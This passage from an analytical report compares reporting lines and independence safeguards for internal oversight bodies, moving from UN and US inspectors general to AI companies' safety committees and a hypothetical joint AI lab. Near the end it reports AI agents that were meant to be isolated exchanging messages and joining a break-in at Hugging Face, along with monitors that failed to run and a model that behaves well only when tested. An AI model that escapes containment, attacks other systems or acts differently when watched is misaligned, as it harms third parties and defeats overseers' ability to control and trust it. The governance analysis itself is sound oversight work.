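This authority was of little use to Inga-Britt Ahlenius in a dispute when she was head of OIOS. She wanted to appoint Robert Appleton, a former US prosecutor who had led a temporary UN task force on procurement fraud, as director of investigations. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's office would not approve the appointment, and his advisers said that Ahlenius had not properly considered female candidates.

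In her end-of-term memo, Ahlenius accused Ban of undermining her office's independence by blocking her choice of staff. She also said he had earlier tried to set up a rival investigations unit under his own control. Ban's chief of staff, Vijay Nambiar, replied that her account was unbalanced and left out or misrepresented important facts. Ban's side accepted that OIOS was operationally independent but said it still had to follow the UN's normal recruitment rules.

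Both sides could cite the 1995 rules, which gave the head the power to appoint but also said that Secretariat policies would apply, including special measures to improve the status of women. The Assembly's 1999 review also supported Ban's side. An office that checks whether other departments follow the rules is in a weak position to ignore one itself.

But management could do damage without being wrong or acting in bad faith. In its report for the year to July 2010, the Independent Audit Advisory Committee (2010) called for urgent action to fill vacant posts at OIOS, especially those of the directors of investigations and of inspection and evaluation. The committee had already advised the Assembly on how to select the office's staff and define its operational independence, but the Assembly had put off considering this advice until as late as autumn 2011. The disagreement about who could appoint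 a director was still unresolved when Ahlenius's term ended.

The head's authority was also delegated by the Secretary-General, in an instruction from the UN's own management department. OIOS's *How we work* still describes that authority as "a certain degree of autonomy" over staff and resources.

The lab's safety head should therefore appoint the authority's staff under written rules that the council approves. If management thinks an appointment breaks those rules, it could appeal to the council's committee. The appointment would take effect automatically if the committee did not decide within perhaps 30 days. This arrangement would duplicate some of the personnel department's work. It would also let a bad head hire friends, so the committee would need to see the list of candidates as well as the name of the person chosen.

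An office can shrink even if it has the right to appoint its own staff. US inspectors general (IGs) have the legal right to choose their own employees, but *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the average cabinet department's IG office had lost 19 per cent of its staff since the end of 2024. The government was reducing its whole workforce at the time, so much of this loss could have happened without any hostility to IGs.

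The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* describes a deliberate pattern. The five departmental offices facing the largest combined reductions had all lost their inspector general at the start of the administration, and none had a nominee waiting for confirmation. This could be evidence of intent, or it could mean that an acting head is worse at defending a budget or persuading people to stay. If the second explanation is right, the dismissals did more harm than the missing inspectors general alone would suggest.

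### Pay and furlough ranking

Staff chosen by the safety head may still depend on management for their pay. At Boeing, a company manager may decide the pay rise of a senior engineer who decides, on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whether a part meets the safety rules.

The February 2024 expert panel thought Boeing's reorganisation had helped, but that retaliation was still possible through salary and furlough ranking. It also thought the company now clearly told its staff that these engineers were independent. The panel was judging the structure, so its finding does not show how many engineers managers had punished.

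Salary and furlough ranking are hard to protect because managers set them for everyone and have many legitimate reasons for their decisions. Suppose a manager gives one engineer a 2 per cent rise each year while similar colleagues get 4 per cent. After five years the engineer earns about 9 per cent less than those colleagues, although no single decision looks like a punishment. A low furlough ranking can do harm even if no one is furloughed, because an engineer who sees it may be more careful about whom they annoy.

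Changing who manages the engineers also does little to stop pressure from other people in the factory. In the case that the FAA announced in 2025, an employee from outside the unit pressed for approval of a 737 MAX. The violations in that case took place between September 2023 and February 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, so the new structure had not stopped this kind of pressure.

An outside regulator can help only if it notices the problem. In an October 2024 audit, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general judged that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing were ineffective. That finding gives little reason to rely on the regulator to notice something as subtle as a small pay rise.

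The most secure solution would be for the FAA to employ the engineers itself. It has at times taken over some of their work. After the two 737 MAX crashes, its own inspectors issued the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 they began doing the same for the 787. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing's unit issue certificates in alternate weeks, which it said would free its inspectors to watch the production line. The inspectors had been repeating work that Boeing's staff were qualified to do, which left them less time for other work.

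It would be cheaper to keep the engineers in the company but take decisions about their pay away from its managers. In the lab, the safety head could set the safety staff's pay within a scale approved by the council, and the council's committee could set the head's pay. Their raises could match the average for research staff of similar seniority, so that management could not hold them down without also holding down raises for its researchers. The current audit standards would not be strict enough, because they leave the head's pay to management.

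If the lab had to reduce its workforce, the safety authority would rank its own staff separately. Separate ranking and average pay rises both reduce efficiency. Average rises reward weak reviewers as well as good ones, and a separate ranking may protect a mediocre reviewer while a better scientist elsewhere in the lab loses a job.

### Access to records

A well-paid and fully staffed authority can do little if it cannot see the evidence. The US Justice Department's inspector general faced this problem in a dispute with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which is part of that department. The Inspector General Act gave inspectors general access to "all records" of their agencies. In 2010 the FBI began to argue that this did not cover material protected by other laws, such as grand jury testimony, wiretaps and consumers' credit reports, which the inspector general had generally received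 until then.

FBI lawyers began going through documents before handing them over to the inspector general (IG), which delayed several reviews. The Attorney General or Deputy Attorney General could authorise disclosure, and did so when the IG asked. But Michael Horowitz, who became the Justice Department's IG in 2012, objected that he now needed permission from the leadership he was supposed to oversee.

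Congress first tried barring the Justice Department from spending money to deny its inspector general (IG) timely access to records. In February 2015 the IG, Michael Horowitz, reported that the FBI was still withholding records. That July the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, largely sided with the FBI. It concluded that the IG could see protected material for many purposes but had no right to all of it.

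Under the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, an agency's lawyers can no longer restrict an inspector general's (IG's) access to records by interpreting a law that was written for another purpose. An IG has access despite any other law, unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly mentions the IG and limits access. Grand jury material is a partial exception, because IGs outside the Justice Department need the Attorney General's approval to see it.

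The 2016 law did not provide a quick way to make an agency comply. It supported both IGs whose complaints about withheld documents were described earlier, at the Education Department and Homeland Security. They could complain to Congress, but they could not quickly get a court order for disclosure.

The UN had a similar dispute over a legal opinion when OIOS, its internal oversight office, wanted to audit how the Kuwait compensation commission decided claims. In 2002 the UN's Office of Legal Affairs concluded that OIOS could check the arithmetic but not "quasi-judicial processes". OIOS disagreed, carried on and reported the dispute to the Secretary-General and the General Assembly. The Independent Inquiry Committee found no record that either had acted. The commission let the auditors in but rejected most of their recommendations.

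In both cases, management's lawyers decided what the organisation's auditor could examine. The lab could send such questions to a lawyer appointed by the council, and give the safety authority access until that lawyer ruled. This would mean paying for two legal departments, which would sometimes disagree.

Auditors can also limit their own scope. OIOS staff thought the Oil-for-Food contracts were outside their remit because a Security Council committee approved them. The contracts were in New York, where the auditors could have checked their prices, and the inquiry concluded that a thorough audit could have uncovered the kickbacks. When the auditors asked the programme's managers where to concentrate, the managers sent them to look at work in Iraq. The lab's reviewers might make the same mistake and assume they should not question a training run once the council has voted for it.

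Management can also restrict what the auditor tells the governing body. In 2000 Nair proposed that OIOS report on Oil-for-Food directly to the Security Council. Sevan objected, and Nair dropped the idea after the Deputy Secretary-General telephoned to refuse. Reports to the General Assembly involved difficult negotiations with Sevan, and the inquiry thought these had probably made the reports less candid. A direct reporting line is therefore safest if the founding agreement creates it, so that a senior official cannot block it.

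For the February finding, the authority would need to read test results and logs on the lab's own systems, without asking the research teams for copies. When reviewers ask for copies, the teams learn what the reviewers suspect and have time to prepare an explanation. Asking also lets a busy or reluctant engineer decide what counts as relevant.

Broad access also creates a security risk. Each reviewer who has it could leak the lab's models or lose a password to a spy, so the director-general could fairly argue for keeping the number of reviewers small. The lab could let reviewers read files but not copy them, and record which files they open. But management could use that record to see what the authority was investigating, so the council's committee should keep it and have its own technical staff maintain it.

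## Reporting lines at AI companies and in a joint AI lab

AI companies already have bodies that review new models for safety, and they have published some details about whom those bodies report to. OpenAI has published the most, partly because two US states attached conditions to its restructuring.

### OpenAI's committee and advisory group

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit still controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change after OpenAI accepted terms on safety.

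Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board instead of the company's. The company must give the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security matters, and the committee can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend all the company's board meetings. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

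This gives the committee more formal power than most bank risk officers have, but the two boards overlap. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board, Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined it in September 2026. Under the agreement with California, the committee keeps its power to halt releases. But the nonprofit can make material changes to the committee's authority if it first notifies the Attorney General, and it is unclear how far such changes could go.

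Management has much more control over the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence before a release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or delegate makes the decision and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse the decision, but these rules do not require the group to tell the board when management rejects its advice.

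Members of OpenAI's group come up for reappointment every year, whereas the UN limits its head of oversight to a single term to remove the hope of reappointment. The committee can stop a release, but it relies on management's appointees for information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU law, left these decision rules in place. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the older framework in August.

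The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's direction, that it had formally requested two model delays. He said that its requests for more information had led to other delays, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, quotes this testimony as encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened. Even if management accepted a delay of two days, it might resist one of three months.

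The campaign also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though the committee's members are part-time. The nonprofit should be able to get such staff easily, because the company must provide the services and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, including access to the company's models and employees. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also includes this condition. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The UN's auditors had no such right and had to negotiate with the programmes they audited.

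In the meantime the committee relies on the company's own safety staff, and management decides how to organise them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Management can also dismiss those staff. In autumn 2026 it fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. A week later they wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee, the advisory group and another oversight body. They denied leaking to the press or exceeding their mandates with outside organisations, and feared that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The letter gives only their side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons. But nothing in the agreement with California obliges management to consult the committee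 before it dismisses safety staff, and these three were writing to the committee after they had already lost their jobs.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives one employee much of the work that OpenAI gives its advisory group. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's rules on catastrophic risk. Under the October 2024 version, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safe enough to release. The officer had to tell the board promptly about breaches that posed a serious risk. Employees could report breaches anonymously to the officer, or to a director if the complaint was about the officer. The policy did not give the officer a fixed term or special protection from dismissal. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

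In October 2024 the post went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. A co-founder is probably harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee. But the Basel Committee advised banks not to let a chief risk officer hold a second executive job, and a chief science officer who also judges the safety of new models has the conflict of interest that this advice is meant to prevent.

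Anthropic also has an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. In 2026, when the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority. Kingston, a business ethicist, dates this to 14 April.

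Anthropic describes the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders, rather than overseeing individual training runs. If the Responsible Scaling Officer objected to a run and the chief executive disagreed, the trustees could try to persuade the board to intervene and could replace directors who refused, but replacing them could easily take longer than the dispute. The Trust is more useful as a general reason for directors to take safety seriously than as a place to appeal a decision about a particular run.

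Google DeepMind has published less about its arrangements. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, internal councils review and approve the response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, leads one of them, the AGI Safety Council. The framework does not specify who can appoint or remove the councils' members, or who settles a disagreement between a council and the executives. Since Google owns the company, Google's management presumably makes the final decision.

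| Body | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Presumably the same board | Presumably the same board |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The same person, at least by not renewing the term | The same person; the board may reverse the decision |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified in the 2024 policy | Not specified | Not specified; decided jointly with the chief executive |
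| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | The trustees, by not renewing a term | It takes no decisions on models |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### The EU Code and the case for internal audit

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks for more than these documents describe. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must assign four responsibilities for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm: overseeing how the company manages the risk, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that the whole arrangement works.

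The Code gives an example of a division of responsibilities that meets the requirement. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives in charge of research and products are responsible for managing the risks they create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or product development. A head of internal audit or someone in a similar role provides assurance. This is close to the three lines model, with the chief risk officer in the second line.

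The Code also covers resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Under it, companies should promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions without fear of retaliation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used the Code to build a template for companies' safety frameworks, with a heading for each of these subjects (METR, 2025). But the Code does not give the chief risk officer a veto, a fixed term or protection from dismissal, so a company could comply and still let its chief executive dismiss the officer for refusing to approve a run.

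OpenAI's response shows how much discretion the Code leaves companies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary, responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework names neither a chief risk officer nor a head of internal audit. Material updates to it go to both the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee. If the Irish directors objected to a model, they could perhaps keep it off the European market, but they would struggle to stop a training run in the United States.

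In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued that these companies should set up an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. He expects the team to find weak risk practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and provide a contact point for whistleblowers. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could check how often management had rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice and whether the board's safety committee had heard about it.

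Schuett also names three limits of internal audit: it slows work down, senior management can capture it, and it helps only if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The second limit also appears in Rittenberg's surveys. The third may be more serious in an AI lab, because few people understand both auditing and model training, and a research team can usually offer them more interesting work.

Schuett also co-wrote *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for thinking a system safe enough for a particular use. An approver could use this document before a run. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement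 learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The company treats full safety cases as a goal it has not yet reached.

A written argument would help the invented lab's safety head because the research team would have to explain the smaller model's behaviour. It would help less if the director-general decided whether the explanation was good enough. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen discuss the idea of a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI start-ups. Such a committee could judge the explanation instead, if its members had the time and the knowledge.

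### What the proposals for a joint lab leave open

People who propose a joint international lab often call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Their proposals mostly concern who would join, what the lab would do and who would share the benefits, with much less about who a safety body inside the lab would report to.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a single lab for developing advanced AI, with member states prohibiting such work everywhere else in the world. They want the lab to be highly secure and focused on safety, but they don't specify who could dismiss the head of its safety body or overrule a refusal. A monopoly would make a refusal easier in one respect, because no rival could overtake the lab during a three-month delay, but it would also leave few outside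 experts to give the council a second opinion.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes several possible bodies, including an AI Safety Project modelled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN. The project would bring researchers together to make AI safer and give them computing power and access to advanced models, though it would rely on AI companies for that access. Because it would do safety research instead of racing to build the most capable systems, the question of who may stop a training run would hardly arise.

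CERN's founding convention would be a poor model for a safety authority. The council of member states appoints the director-general by a two-thirds majority, and appoints and dismisses other staff on the director-general's recommendation. If the invented lab's founders copied these provisions without an exception, the director-general could propose dismissing the safety head, and only the director-general and the council would have a formal role in choosing a replacement. The council could refuse the dismissal, but it would be voting on a case that management had prepared.

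### The refused run under three arrangements

Suppose the hypothetical lab plans to start its run on 2 March. On 12 February, after seeing the test results, the safety head refuses approval and recommends a three-month delay. The director-general objects, and what happens next depends on the reporting line.

**Direct reporting.** The safety head sends the refusal and the test results to the council's committee and copies the director-general, so the committee knows about the dispute the same day. The director-general cannot start the run and has to appeal. The committee's next ordinary meeting is in April, so its chair calls a special one for 24 February. Members question both sides and read an opinion from outside experts they chose the previous year.

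Only the council can reverse the refusal. If the council upholds it, the run waits until June. The safety head keeps the job but has embarrassed governments that promised results, and must keep working beside the director-general. If the council reverses it, the run starts on time, and the safety head will find it harder to refuse again, because the director-general can cite this refusal as a false alarm.

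Under dual reporting, the safety head must send the same report to the director-general and the committee. The director-general asks for a week to settle the matter before anyone tells the committee, and the head agrees. During that week the research team offers to run more tests and to stop the run if certain warning signs appear. This could be a better solution than a three-month delay, and the director-general can arrange it faster than any council. But the committee may first hear of it on 20 February, as an agreed plan, and never see how bad the original results were.

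If the head doesn't accept the offer, the two superiors may disagree about the refusal, and the US rule for bank risk officers doesn't cover such a disagreement. If the lab's agreement lets the director-general overrule the head and inform the committee, the run starts on 2 March. If it requires both superiors to agree to a reversal, the refusal stands until the committee agrees too. The director-general can also penalize the head for the dispute at the next appraisal, if the director-general is the one who writes it.

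**The safety head has a protected fixed term but reports to management.** The head serves a single five-year term, which the director-general cannot end early. On 12 February, the head refuses to approve the run, without fear of dismissal. The director-general, who makes the final decision, overrules the refusal on 13 February, and the run starts as planned. If the head's only route to the council is an annual report, the council may not learn of the dispute until the following January.

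The head risks little personally by refusing, perhaps being left out of a few meetings. The refusal also has some effect, because the director-general knows that a written warning exists and would have to explain it if the run did harm. But only the director-general, who wants to ignore the warning, hears it in time to act on it.

| Arrangement | When the council's committee learns | Who can reverse the refusal | Start of the run | Main cost to the head |
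|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reporting | 12 February | The council | June, or 2 March if reversed | Anger from governments and management |
| Dual reporting | About 20 February, perhaps as an agreed plan | Unclear unless the agreement specifies it | 2 March or later | A poor appraisal |
| Fixed term, reporting to management | Perhaps the following January | The director-general | 2 March | Exclusion from meetings |

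A small change would make the third arrangement much better. If the director-general's reversal took effect only seven days after the council received the refusal and the reasons for overruling it, the council would know by 20 February and could still act. This resembles the seven-day letter that US inspectors general can send, except that the head would not have to decide whether the problem was flagrant enough to justify a letter.

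### Delay and dependence on management

The three outcomes also depend on what happens during the dispute. In an audit, slow negotiation usually helps management, but here it helps the safety head because the run cannot start without approval.

This advantage disappears if management may proceed without an answer, as OpenAI's leaders can when the Safety Advisory Group has not given its view. Requiring an answer also has a risk, because a safety head who never answers has an unlimited veto without having to justify it. The lab could set a deadline for the head's decision and send the question to the council's committee if the head misses it. Automatic approval at the deadline would be worse, because a research team could then gain by submitting its evidence late or in a form that takes weeks to read.

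Pausing a training run is expensive even when everyone accepts the reason for it. OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It announced the pause on 18 August 2026 and restarted the run on 28 August. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing. OpenAI accepted the delay and the extra computing after its models had broken into another company's systems and the news was public, so a safety head who asks for the same pause before anything has gone wrong has a harder case to make.

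The director-general and the safety head can also agree on the evidence but disagree about whether to delay a run. Suppose a three-month delay would cost the lab $90 million, and both think the run has a 5 per cent chance of causing $4 billion of harm, which the delay would prevent. The expected harm is 0.05 × $4 billion = $200 million, so the delay is worth its cost. But if the lab would suffer only a quarter of the harm and the director-general counts only that part, the expected loss falls to $50 million, and going ahead looks better. More tests would not settle this disagreement. The council has to decide whose losses count, preferably in the founding agreement.

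The lab can reduce the time machines stand idle during an appeal by starting the review earlier. If the research team has to submit its evidence 30 days before a run, the safety head can take ten days to decide and the council another ten to hear an appeal before the run is due to start. This works less well once a run has started, because a model's behaviour may change during training. The documentation that OpenAI has called for would also cover decisions to continue a run. A refusal halfway through wastes more computing time and attracts more pressure, so the lab should decide in advance which results would require a stop.

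The safety authority may also depend on management for the resources to test a model. It needs a copy of the model, computers to run it on, and people who know how to look for hidden faults. Increasingly, it also needs other AI models to read logs that are too long for people. If the lab's research teams build and operate these monitoring models, the teams can leave them switched off even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

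OpenAI has acknowledged a failure of this sort. Its monitors, which read the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the evaluations that led to the 2026 break-in. A safety authority that controlled its own monitoring would not have to rely on a research team to remember to run it. The authority would also need a monitoring model that did not share the fault it was looking for. If the smaller model in the invented lab behaves well only when it recognises a test, a close relative of that model may be unreliable for reviewing its logs. The authority could use an older model or one from another developer, but that model would miss things that the lab's best model would detect.

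### Whether a separate authority would know enough

Separating the safety authority from management could deprive the authority of knowledge it needs. A safety head who sees only formal submissions will learn only what the research teams choose to write down. The teams may never write down much of what matters in a training run, such as an engineer's suspicion that a test result looks too good.

Korbak and colleagues give this concern some support when they write that people who work on safety inside a company see risks before anyone else. Korbak had investigated why OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor, a question that a committee reading a quarterly summary might not have known to ask. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues similarly worry that their AI Safety Project could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems, where they learn from being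 close to the work and can influence it.

But closeness did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to an evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing the models' hacking skills on 7 July. Around 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

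The people who made these decisions had full access. They may have lacked someone whose job was to ask why isolated agents were communicating at all, and who could stop the tests until there was an answer. An outside reviewer might also have missed the significance, and the warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they were. Distance from management would not have helped by itself, because a committee can't ask good questions about incidents it hasn't heard about. It is unclear whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes.

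Reviewers can also work alongside researchers without sharing their reporting line, contrary to the objection's assumption. The lab's safety reviewers could sit with the research teams, much as Boeing's engineers work in the factory. They could attend the teams' meetings and read their logs while answering only to the safety head.

Reviewers risk adopting the researchers' view of what counts as a normal result. The lab could move reviewers between teams, but each move would waste knowledge that took months to build. Or it could keep the reviewers in place and have a few colleagues who have never worked with the team read the evidence before the safety head decides. This would take several days for each run, and the lab would have time for it if the evidence arrives 30 days ahead.

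Expertise can also come from outside. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped to bring expertise to the Safety and Security Committee's oversight. One knowledgeable member can help a committee ask better questions but cannot follow every training run. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Korbak and colleagues, one of whom had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal as a reason to reduce such access. Management can revoke access that it grants, so the joint lab's council would do better to contract with evaluators itself.

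Giving a safety reviewer access is easier than getting researchers to speak candidly. Researchers may stop sharing early worries with a reviewer who might report them to a dozen governments, just as agency managers may say less to an inspector general who writes to Congress about every dispute. Researchers may also discuss awkward matters in person instead of in writing. The safety head could reduce this by promising to discuss early suspicions with the team before reporting them, as long as the promise ended once a result crossed a threshold set in advance.

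Unlike an auditor, the safety head can also withhold approval of a run until the research team explains a strange result. This gives the team a strong reason to explain, but also a strong reason to give the explanation most likely to get the run approved. The head still needs reviewers who know the work well enough to judge whether the explanation is right.
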